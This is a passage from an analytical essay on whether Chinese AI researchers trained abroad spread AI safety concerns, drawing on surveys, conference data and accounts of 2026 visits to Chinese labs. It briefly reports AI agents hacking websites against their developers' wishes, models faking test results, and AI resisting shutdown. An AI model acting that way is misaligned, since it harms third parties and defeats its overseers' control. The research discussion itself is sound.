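*R²AI* lists Zhou, a senior scientist with a long American career, as its last author, and a Western research agenda appears on its first page. It looks like the clearest case of a returnee passing safety ideas to people in China, but it is less clear what his years abroad had to do with it. Dalrymple and his colleagues published the agenda in May 2024, long after Zhou had left IBM, so he can't have brought it home with him. The author list doesn't show who found the agenda first, and a junior co-author may even have shown it to Zhou.

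Returnee supervisors probably pass some of this on, since supervisors pass on most things. Without the missing CVs, the list of key groups doesn't show whether they do so more than domestically trained supervisors. One way to find out would be to sort the last authors in Concordia's database by where they earned their doctorates, then compare what their students cite before and after joining the group. The earlier citations would help separate a supervisor's influence from a selection effect.

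Supervisors also pass on habits of conversation, and here there may be a real difference between a Chinese department and an American one. Labenz asked a Chinese professor with a long list of safety papers whether his colleagues compared their "p(doom)", the slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, over lunch. He also asked whether they read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superhuman AI. The professor said no to both. The scenario was "too political", and he was curious whether Americans really talked like that at lunch. (They do, at least around San Francisco.)

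A doctoral student in that department might learn to build an excellent deception benchmark but rarely hear anyone say that AI could kill everyone. If the department is typical, foreign-trained and domestically trained researchers may differ little in technical knowledge but considerably in how familiar the worst scenarios feel. One lunch conversation is weak evidence for this, and Labenz gives no names, so readers can't check where the professor trained.

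Universities produce most Chinese safety research, partly because China has no equivalent of the small independent charities that built the field in America and Britain. A ChinaTalk writer who used to live in Beijing met many ambitious people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time. They had almost nowhere to do it outside "an underfunded PhD track" and a handful of positions, and people expected graduates who cared about AI risk to get a "real" job eventually.

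This shortage could spread safety ideas more widely than a well-funded safety sector would. A Tsinghua graduate who writes a thesis on models that fake their test results and then finds no safety job has skills that commercial labs want, and may end up training models at one. In San Francisco, the same person might have joined a safety charity and had no influence on any lab's daily work. But after a year of deadlines at a commercial lab, the thesis could well feel remote. Concordia's database tracks papers and groups, not careers, so it can't show which of these happens more often, or how much of what a university group knows reaches the people who train commercial models.

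### Meetings inside China

A Chinese student can also hear the best-known foreign scientists without leaving the country. WAIC, held in Shanghai every July, is mainly an industry fair, but safety is a growing part of it. Geoffrey Hinton came to Shanghai in 2025. That year the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies also renewed their December 2024 safety pledge at the conference, this time under the association's name and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is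 China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not join the renewal.

In 2026 Concordia AI ran a forum on frontier and agentic AI safety at the conference. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. One topic was recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will design better AI systems with less and less human help. Until recently, a Chinese student would probably have had to go abroad to hear Bengio discuss this in person.

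Domestically trained researchers have a language advantage here. Labenz, who speaks no Chinese, listened to several panels through simultaneous translation and found one almost impossible to follow, while the Chinese speakers in the room had no such trouble. At a conference in Vancouver or Vienna, by contrast, informal conversation is easier for people who have spent five years speaking English at work.

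The Tsinghua hub may matter more in the long run than any single forum. Its speakers named as models Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, both shared workplaces where safety researchers from different organisations meet every day. The hub wants to send students abroad and bring foreign residents to Beijing, and a European professor on its founding board is moving there. If the exchange happens, its short-stay visitors will have far more exposure to safety ideas than most returnees. A student would learn more about AI risk in six months at Constellation than in a five-year optics doctorate at UCLA, although the doctorate looks much more impressive in a career record.

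### Co-authors in America

Researchers in China can also pick up ideas by working with people abroad. Over the past decade, researchers in China and the United States have written more than 46,000 AI papers together, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data reported in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Both countries publish so much that even a small rate of collaboration produces a large total, so the total alone doesn't show close contact.

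NeurIPS papers give a better idea of how often Chinese and American researchers collaborate. In January 2026, WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* analyzed the 5,290 papers from the previous month's meeting and found that 141, or about 3%, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that Tsinghua alone appeared on 390 papers, more than any other institution. Even if all 141 joint papers had a Tsinghua author, which is surely false, 249 of Tsinghua's papers, nearly two thirds, would have had no co-author at an American institution. So most Chinese researchers at the conference were not getting their ideas from an American collaborator on their paper.

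The 141 papers cover all of machine learning, so only a few are likely to concern safety, and the published count doesn't separate returnees from their colleagues. Returnees probably have more American co-authors, because they can write to their old supervisors. But domestically trained researchers also have contacts in America, where most of the Chinese graduates whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced have stayed. A former undergraduate classmate may be as good a source of informal news from California as a doctoral adviser.

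### Conferences abroad and the barriers to reaching them

Thousands of Chinese researchers attend NeurIPS every year, and an analysis by The Economist found that researchers with a Chinese academic background produced roughly half of the 2025 papers. In March 2026 the organisers nearly lost many of these researchers by publishing a rule that seemed to exclude Chinese institutions under American sanctions. Four days later they withdrew the rule and apologised, as The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) recounts. They said they had meant to exclude only people on a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

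The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential body in Chinese science, announced that it would not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when it assesses scientists. It kept to this decision after the apology and the end of the rule.

Under a ban on sanctioned institutions, a returnee from Stanford and a colleague who had never left Shenzhen would have lost the same access if they worked for the same sanctioned company. The association's decision, by contrast, matters most to people whose careers depend on Chinese academic assessment, so it affects university staff more than lab engineers. Among university staff, it probably hurts the domestically trained more. A returnee who has friends in Toronto and is considering moving back has much more reason to submit a paper that earns no credit at home than a young lecturer in Wuhan with a promotion review coming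 up.

Visa refusals would also tend to hurt a student who has never been abroad more than a returnee, who can keep talking to old colleagues by email. Restrictions from the Chinese side, such as officials advising against a trip or an employer holding on to passports, would more likely fall on senior lab staff, because they know things worth protecting. At DeepSeek, the authors with American ties were the most accomplished group, so these restrictions might affect returnees more. Holding a conference outside the United States avoids the need for an American visa, as when the International Conference on Machine Learning met in Seoul in the summer of 2026.

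Researchers can still read papers despite these barriers, but they lose conversation, where returnees start with an advantage. More conversation doesn't necessarily bring agreement. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes Chinese AI researchers as the group with the closest contact with the American AI community, and reports that they are starting to think that community's only motive is anti-Chinese ideology. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, wrote in September 2026 that he feared a future in which a few companies control the most advanced AI. Many American safety researchers share this fear, but Liu named Anthropic as the company he least wanted to win, and gave that as a reason to stay at DeepSeek and release its models openly.

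The most senior scientists can get around most of these obstacles because governments and institutes invite them to small meetings. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, lists Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan among its contributors. Yao and Zhou are returnees with decades of foreign contacts, and they have little need of a NeurIPS poster session to meet researchers from abroad. A domestically trained doctoral student usually gets no such invitation, so a closed conference or a refused visa can take away the student's only chance that year to argue about AI risk with someone who sees it differently.

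## Surveys: whether education abroad goes with more concern about risk

Nobody appears to have published a survey of whether researchers in China who trained abroad worry more about AI than those who trained domestically. In the nearest comparison, from 2019, AI researchers with a Chinese first degree were less familiar with safety research than those with an American one, but they rated aligning AI with human values as slightly more important.

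### What students in Beijing thought

Peking University and Tsinghua University train many of the people Chinese labs want to hire. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students, about half from each university. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7% disagreed. The Chinese government should regulate AI, according to 85% (the article's opening summary misprints this as 31%). Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, while 43% opposed it.

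17% of students agreed that AI could pose a threat to humanity, 64% disagreed, and 19% were neutral or unsure. These figures are hard to interpret because the printed question asks how worried students are that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but the results describe agreement that it could. A student who thought AI might end humanity in five hundred years, but wasn't worried about it, could reasonably have answered either way.

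The students would also look either relaxed or rather worried about AI if a survey used only one of two ranking questions. When they ranked likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk got the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance. These answers are compatible, since someone can think nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause extinction and still think extinction is one of the worst things AI could cause.

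Corvino and Li compare their results with American polls. In a YouGov poll, 44% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a pause. A Chinese student who moves to America may therefore find the people around her more worried than her old classmates. Yet 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, compared with 49% of the students. Another American poll also ranked AI last among the causes of extinction. The American polls were about a year older and covered adults of all ages and levels of education, so the differences may have little to do with country.

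The survey had no returnee group, so it does not show how time abroad changes people's views. It was open to current students of any subject, and a law student's answer counted as much as one from a student training language models. It gives a rough baseline for the views of people who might later join a lab, whether or not they went abroad first.

Tsinghua students in the survey said they were more familiar with AI than Peking University students did, but they were less inclined to believe it would ever be more intelligent than humans. This bears on whether knowledge brings concern, but knowing about AI is different from knowing the arguments about its risks. An engineering student who has struggled to make a robot arm pick up a cup may have good reasons to doubt that machines will soon be more intelligent than humans, and may never have read about loss of control.

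An older Chinese survey reached people closer to the labs. The Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, run by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term that covered everything from human-level AI to superintelligence. Corvino and Li, citing results from May 2023, report that 76% thought it could be achieved. They add that most participants did not expect it before 2050 and around 90% expected it only after 2120. The second claim is so much stronger than the first that one of them may be a mistake. Either way, many participants apparently thought strong AI was decades away, which would give them a reason not to worry yet, even if they had read a lot of safety research.

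When the same centre asked a Chinese sample about remedies, respondents, like the students, supported rules much more than pauses. About 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause on all research on large models, but 91% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in public-facing services.

These results are now dated. Someone finishing a master's degree at Tsinghua in April 2024 could have worked at a lab for two years since then. Opinion among researchers has also shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

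### Researchers with a Chinese first degree

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they wrote to, 524 responded at least partly. They also looked up where respondents had taken their first degree, and published separate averages for those who had taken it in China and in the United States. The number of people behind each average is in brackets.

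| Question | Scale | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety research | 0 to 4 | 1.98 (42) | 2.48 (56) |
| Importance of making AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 0 to 3 | 2.53 (23) | 2.19 (31) |
| Importance of preventing critical AI failures | 0 to 3 | 2.58 (22) | 2.57 (43) |
| Importance of preventing privacy-violating surveillance | 0 to 3 | 2.10 (27) | 2.50 (30) |
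| Trust in the Chinese government to shape AI in the public interest | 0 to 3 | 1.30 (14) | 0.14 (27) |

Going by the standard errors, if the two groups were the same, a familiarity gap at least as large as the half point observed would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For the alignment gap, the figure is about 6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff. With this many questions, a few gaps of that size are likely even if the groups don't differ. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and people differ in how readily they call themselves experts.

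If both gaps are real, the group that knew less about AI safety gave alignment a higher priority, which does not fit well with the idea that contact with safety research makes people care. The wording may explain this, because "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" could describe a chatbot that avoids offensive language as well as a superintelligence that does not harm humanity. The two groups' answers were nearly identical on critical failures, for which the examples were a regional power cut and a trillion-dollar market crash.

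Respondents with Chinese and American first degrees differed most in trust. Those with a Chinese first degree trusted the Chinese government far more. They also gave higher average trust scores, out of 3, to both Chinese technology companies (1.29, against 0.46 from those with an American first degree) and Western companies (1.56 against 1.16). This fits Brian Tse's view that experts in the two countries differ less about the risks than about how to handle them.

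But very few of the respondents worked in China. Zhang and colleagues asked only people working in the United States or China about the two countries' militaries, and just ten of the 126 answers came from outside the United States. Most respondents with a Chinese first degree had probably left China and not returned, so the comparison is largely between Chinese emigrants and Americans. It suggests that time abroad had not made the emigrants as familiar with AI safety as their American colleagues. Researchers who never left China may have been as familiar with it as the emigrants, or less so.

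One of the paper's regressions does include respondents who worked in China. After adjustment for gender, type of employer and place of first degree, people working in the United States rated the 13 governance issues an average of 0.2 points lower than people working in China. The difference was not significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. If real, it would suggest that people working in China are more concerned about AI in general, but most of the 13 issues, such as hiring bias and data privacy, have little to do with frontier AI safety.

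### Why "first degree in Asia" is a poor stand-in

The largest regular survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI. The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, people who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a higher median chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and expected machines that outperform humans sooner. They were also less likely to take part, responding at 84% of the overall rate. These answers are evidence against the idea that an Asian education generally produces complacency about AI.

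We still can't learn much about Chinese labs from this. AI Impacts would put a researcher who came home to China with an Illinois doctorate in the same Asian group as one who took all his degrees in Hangzhou. The group would also include a classmate who stayed in California and an engineer from Mumbai who has never been to China. Its average therefore can't show whether foreign-trained researchers in Chinese labs worry more than domestically trained ones.

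Most people in the Asian-educated category are probably emigrants. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia but only 12% worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had also studied there, about two thirds of the Asian-educated group must have been working elsewhere. If returnees to China made up 8% of such a group, and their time abroad had raised the share of them who worry about extinction by 20 percentage points, the share for the whole group would rise by only 1.6 points, too little to notice.

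AI Impacts published its next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and removed people they had invited by mistake. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Such a large change in about a year makes it risky to compare returnees surveyed in one year with domestically trained researchers surveyed in another.

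The headline figures combine all respondents. A split by region of first degree would have the same problem as in 2023, and staff at frontier labs would be hard to find in it. According to Portfolio, the organisers think such staff are probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less in the conferences and journal the survey draws its names from.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey with many more respondents in China. Of the 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024, 3,765 named the country they worked in, and 8% of those, or about 300 people, worked in China. They may be the largest group of AI researchers in China to have answered an international survey about AI's risks. The published analysis compares men with women, researchers in companies with those in universities, and believers in AGI with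 sceptics, but it gives no results for China or by place of education. The questionnaire was only in English, so people who had lived abroad were probably more likely to answer it.

Only about 3% of respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. This is compatible with the 10% median from AI Impacts in the same year, which reflects respondents' estimates of how likely a disaster is. A researcher can think there is a one in ten chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about fake videos now. If returnees differ from their colleagues mainly in how likely they think a catastrophe is, a question about their biggest worry could easily miss the difference.

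### Whether people who know the arguments worry more

Training abroad may bring more contact with safety ideas, but it will raise concern only if that contact changes minds. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they knew and what they believed. He invited mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, some professional contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, England. About one in ten of those invited replied.

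Many knew little of the vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on, the figure was 63%. Another 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which understates how many had.)

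The experts who knew the term were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

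Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That is plausible, but people's views could also affect what they read. Someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while someone who finds the worry silly will probably read little about it. Familiarity and concern could also share a cause, such as a job on a safety team, which requires the reading and attracts people who are already concerned.

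The safety researchers could account for much of the correlation. They made up 9.3% of respondents, which was probably only eight people, because the percentages for the different careers fit a total of 86 respondents rather than 111. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than the other respondents, this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the others.

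People can also have the idea without knowing the term. About half of Field's respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the name for a closely related argument. A Chinese engineer could have worked out why an AI might resist shutdown, or read about it in Chinese, and still score zero on a test of English terms. A returnee would have an advantage on that test even if both had thought equally hard about the problem.

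Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to test cause and effect. He randomly assigned people one of four texts and measured their opinions before and after they read it. Three warned about advanced technology: one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an older essay by Bill Joy. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect.

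Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, whereas a doctoral student in Berkeley may hear the arguments for five years from people she likes, and can ask them questions. This could well change her mind where a short excerpt would not, but nobody has tested it on Chinese students.

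Other surveys also give little sign that familiarity makes much difference. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People tend to give round numbers, which can hide differences in the median, so the averages might still have differed. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, each extra point of familiarity with AI safety, on a scale from 0 to 4, went with 0.1 points more support for prioritizing it, on a scale from −2 to 2. This small link was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

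People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can already be much more concerned about it than others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event began, the audience put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. Anyone who surveyed the audience only afterward might have attributed this concern to the speakers. Similarly, if Chinese students who go abroad are already more concerned about AI risk than those who stay, studying at Berkeley could appear to influence their views more than it does.

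### How many people a direct survey would need

A one-off survey of lab researchers would be much cheaper than following students for years, and it could at least establish whether there is a gap to explain. Suppose 17% of domestically trained researchers think AI might threaten human existence, like the students in Beijing, and the true figure for returnees is 27%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

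*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. Shares of 17% and 27% require about 265 people in each group.

No single lab is likely to have that many returnees. In the 2026 count of DeepSeek authors, 80 had an American institution on record and 145 had only Chinese ones. Even if all of them replied, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 or 17 percentage points or more. Field and AI Impacts got response rates of about 10%. At that rate, getting 265 replies from returnees would take about 2,650 invitations, more than seven times the 356 DeepSeek authors in the count. The organisers would need several labs, a much better response rate, or both.

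Surveyors would also have to ask respondents where they had studied and worked. If they relied on publication databases instead, and half of the people classed as returnees had never left China, they would need about 980 people in each group, which means finding another 1,400 respondents in total. Adding two questions about degrees and jobs abroad would be much easier.

The real gap may also be smaller than 10 points. Suppose time abroad raised familiarity with AI safety by half a point, the difference between the Chinese and American groups in the 2019 survey, and that the small link between familiarity and priority in that survey was causal. Support for giving safety more priority would then rise by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Detecting that effect would take over 5,000 people in each group, and it would be too small to matter much. To make a meaningful difference, training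 abroad would have to work through something stronger than familiarity, such as years among colleagues who worry about AI risk.

### Whether people would answer honestly

Students had to give their WeChat IDs to collect the 3 to 20 yuan payment for the Beijing survey. Corvino and Li describe the answers as anonymous but acknowledge that fear of the state may have led people to give acceptable answers, and that they could do little to prevent this. They also note that the strong support for regulation and for cooperation with America matched the government's preferences. This match makes the 85% figure hard to take at face value, though it doesn't prove the answers were insincere, since many Americans also want regulation.

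Lab researchers also have to consider their employer. An engineer may not want her manager to learn that she considers the company's main product a threat to humanity, or the safety team a waste of money. Removing names may not protect her. To compare foreign-trained and domestically trained researchers of the same age in the same job, a survey must collect each person's age, job and education, and a lab may have only one 31-year-old on its training team with a doctorate from Toronto. Returnees are the smaller group, so they are easier to identify from their answers.

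If both groups hide their worries equally often, the survey will understate any gap between them. If one group hides them more often, the survey can show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose 30% of each group privately believes that AI threatens human existence, but a third of the worried domestically trained researchers hide their worry, compared with a tenth of the worried returnees. The survey would find 20% and 27%, and a reader might conclude that foreign universities teach people to fear AI. If returnees were the more cautious group, perhaps because their foreign ties attract attention, the same survey would suggest that they worry less.

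One standard remedy is to hide individual answers with a coin toss. Each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere, but half of all respondents should say yes because of the coin, so the organisers can work out the true share for the group. The coin also adds noise, so the survey would need more people. True shares of 17% and 27% would appear as 58.5% and 63.5%, and the survey would need about 1,490 people in each group instead of 265. The method would work only if the engineers believed that nobody could see how their coin landed.

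## Visits and interviews: what lab researchers say about safety

In the spring of 2026, a group of mostly Western writers talked to researchers at most of China's leading AI labs and agreed that few of these researchers had much to say about the long-term dangers of AI. Interviews with two returnees, one at a large technology company and one who had just left ByteDance, also contain very little on the subject. None of the interviewers asked returnees and domestically trained researchers the same questions, so we can learn more from these conversations about why researchers keep quiet than about whether training abroad makes a difference.

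### Nine days, four cities

SAIL Media took the group to Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen over nine days, beginning in late April. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the American institute Ai2, described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, and Kevin Xu described it in his newsletter, Interconnected. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, wrote *Mandate of AI* (Wang, 2026). A British researcher then at the China Media Project wrote China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. White (2026), a technology chief at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, wrote *Eight Days in China*.

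Xu visited eleven labs and institutes: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance's Seed division, 01.ai, RWKV, the AI teams of Xiaomi and Ant Group, and an institute at Tsinghua. He estimates that his group talked to researchers from about 85% of the leading labs. Some meetings took place in big conference rooms, where he felt the visitors looked like foreign dignitaries, and others over pizza, at dinner or in hotel lobbies. Because many of these conversations were private, Xu reports composite observations without attributing them to particular labs.

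The hosts wanted to make a good impression. The Beijing News quoted an anonymous source who called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The group also met only a few people at each company, and China Chatbot warns that those people may not have been typical.

The five accounts are not independent. The travellers attended many of the same meetings and compared notes afterwards. Lambert read a draft of Wang's essay, and Wang commented on a draft of the China Chatbot piece, which relies partly on Xu's memory for one important conversation. Where the accounts agree, they count as roughly one observation by several careful people.

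The travellers' accounts don't always agree. White wrote that in eight days nobody described their work on AI agents as a way to replace colleagues, and that he found none of the American anxiety about jobs. But three of the other travellers heard researchers define AGI as AI that could replace them, and the group met a Moonshot researcher who did worry about the job market. Both reports could be accurate, since a researcher can expect to lose her own job to AI without intending her work to replace colleagues. Still, a traveller's claim that nobody in Chinese AI talks about something may only mean that nobody brought it up in his own conversations.

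### The people who met the visitors

Lambert found that active students made up a large proportion of the core contributors at all the labs. According to Xu, most of these "interns" were doctoral students who stayed for a year or two and had the same access to data and computing power as full-time employees. The labs told him that the field was too new for long experience to matter much, and that universities lacked the chips for students to try out their ideas.

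The interns were in their mid-twenties on average. Xu wrote that most came from Chinese universities and had not studied abroad, but they spent a lot of time on X and could discuss technical subjects in English fairly easily. This fits the data on DeepSeek authors, a little over half of whom had only Chinese institutions on record. It also suggests that domestically trained researchers do much of the central work, so if only the returnees at a lab knew about AI risk, many of the people doing its central work would not.

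White is the only one of the five who divides lab staff by where they studied. He describes most labs as a mix of returnees with American or British graduate degrees and researchers from Chinese universities who mainly speak Chinese. In his view, the returnees keep the lab in touch with research abroad through papers, social media and conferences, while their colleagues know more about domestic computing systems. If he is right, foreign safety ideas would reach a lab mostly through its returnees.

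But White also reports that every researcher he spoke with read X daily, although China blocks the site and users need special software to reach it. This makes contact with Western ideas much less exclusive to returnees. Xu points out that Western AI researchers share their worries about safety on X. An intern who follows them to learn about new models has therefore probably seen the arguments about risk too. White doesn't connect a researcher's education with any view about safety.

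White's report of a "genuine mix" is compatible with Xu's statement that "most" had not studied abroad, partly because White was describing whole labs and Xu was describing interns. How labs choose who meets visitors may also matter. Suppose one researcher in five is a returnee, and each returnee is three times as likely as any other researcher to be sent to meet English-speaking guests. Returnees would then make up about 43% of the researchers those guests meet. White gives no numbers, so his impression could come from a lab with very few returnees.

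### What they said about risk

Lambert asked researchers about the economic effects of AI, its long-term social risks and how models ought to behave. In Interconnects he wrote that far fewer Chinese researchers had sophisticated opinions on these subjects, or any drive to influence them. Even those who spoke excellent English seemed puzzled by the more philosophical questions, which they seemed to consider outside their job. One cited the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run America to explain the desire to build.

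The interns Xu met were much the same. When the group asked what AGI meant, several people at different labs said it was AI that could replace them, and they sounded more curious than worried. They did want AI to be safe, and they thought their government should and could make it safe.

Staff at Moonshot, a company founded by a returnee, were blunter. According to China Chatbot, they called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models when they were so short of computing power. One said he was more concerned about jobs than about existential risk.

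The Moonshot staff had clearly heard of AI safety research, since they had an opinion of it. Their remark is also evidence that they thought the risk was low or that the research could do little about it.

Some researchers with no interest in superintelligence were already having trouble with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. A developer who trained one company's agents told the group that the main challenge was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and also drawn on work by METR, an American evaluator. According to China Chatbot, technicians had been working on the problem for months when China's internet regulator published its opinions on agents shortly after the trip.

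An agent that breaks into websites against its developers' wishes is a small case of loss of control. If a visitor had asked only about AGI, this developer might have sounded as indifferent as the interns. Many engineers may work on frontier safety problems without using the vocabulary of AI safety, which would make a lab seem less concerned in conversation than it is in practice.

The tour's clearest example of foreign safety research inside a Chinese lab is the use of METR's work. China Chatbot doesn't report the developer's education, and anyone who reads English could have found the work online.

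White describes safety in the labs as "present, not dominant". He says most major labs have safety researchers, who work mainly on content moderation, regulatory compliance and misuse. He heard little of the talk about existential danger that he expects at Anthropic or OpenAI. He does not think Chinese researchers are naive about advanced AI, and suggests they may prefer to deal with problems that have already appeared.

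People said somewhat more in private. The China Media Project's researcher gathered from private conversations that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would be a problem in the hands of bad actors. Wang noticed people in China discussing the 245-page Mythos system card online, which describes the model and its safety tests. They were mostly interested in the model's capabilities, but anyone who read the whole document would also have learned a good deal about how an American lab looks for dangerous behaviour.

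The strongest disagreement with the travellers came in the Interconnects comments on Lambert's essay, from someone who claimed to work at one of the labs he had named. The commenter argued that superintelligence is more than an engineering problem and needs people who are "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence". The commenter said it also requires thinking about society, politics and morality, but that in practice a "pure engineering mindset" and power often overwhelm such thinking.

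Nobody can check where the commenter works or studied. If the claim is true, at least one lab employee has thought hard about the questions that puzzled Lambert's hosts, and believes that conditions inside the labs lead people to set such questions aside. The commenter wrote this after the visit, which suggests that the meetings may not have been the best place to hear it.

### An engineer on LessWrong

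Wang had met a very different kind of researcher the year before, on a smaller tour with a few American writers (also covered in jasmi.news, 2025). The researcher, H, had studied in California and leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. Wang withholds his name and employer. She later interviewed him by phone for three hours and published the result as *Topology of "China AI"* (Wang, 2025).

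H scrolls through X when he wakes up and debates on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years. By his own account, the habit began after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, because he found only recycled opinions there, and started spending many hours on LessWrong. He had probably been back from California for years by then, since he spent a decade at Chinese technology companies before he turned to open-source AI. His time in California may still have helped by making him comfortable enough in English to join the debates.

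On LessWrong he seems to have talked mostly about technology. He recalls intense discussions of what the transformer, the design behind large language models, represents, and later of OpenAI's video generator Sora. He mentions danger only in passing in the interview, saying that practitioners in 2022 and 2023 had not yet developed today's "AI doom anxiety". This implies that some now have it, but he doesn't say whether he is one of them, and Wang didn't ask. She describes the published text as heavily edited, so the phrase may be partly hers.

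Wang asked whether Zhihu was China's LessWrong. H said that it more or less was, but only because there was nothing better. He thought that Weibo, once the Chinese equivalent of X, had collapsed, and that the messaging app WeChat had no room for public debate. He complained that China's leading AI scientists live in comfortable bubbles and that hardly anyone dares to criticise them in public, whereas on X people contradict even the famous. Wang was harsher about Zhihu and said that it rewards confident pronouncements, especially from young men with Tsinghua degrees.

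If they are right, a researcher who reads only Chinese sites can learn about AI risk but will seldom see experts argue about it properly. Reading English-language forums would then matter more than having a foreign degree. Researchers with foreign degrees are more likely to read these forums, but the gap is smaller than it used to be, judging by the interns who had never studied abroad and were constantly on X.

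Wang and H also discussed what she calls China's AGI "faith gap". She suggested that few people in China believe in AGI, by which she meant superintelligence, and that founders use the term because it brings prestige and government subsidies. H agreed completely. He could name perhaps one person in the industry who was committed to AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek.

Liang earned his degrees in China, so the one believer H named is a domestically trained researcher. H was talking about belief in AGI, not fear of it, and many people who believe in AGI look forward to it. But if the gap in belief is real, it could keep concern low among both returnees and their colleagues.

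H, a returnee at a big Chinese company, has spent a great deal of time on a forum full of arguments about AI risk, but still prefers to talk about power lines, open-source software and the structure of the industry. We can't tell from one case how common this is. Wang assumes that there are "countless versions of H" in China. Some of them have probably never lived abroad, and an interview with one would have been a useful comparison.

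### A year at ByteDance

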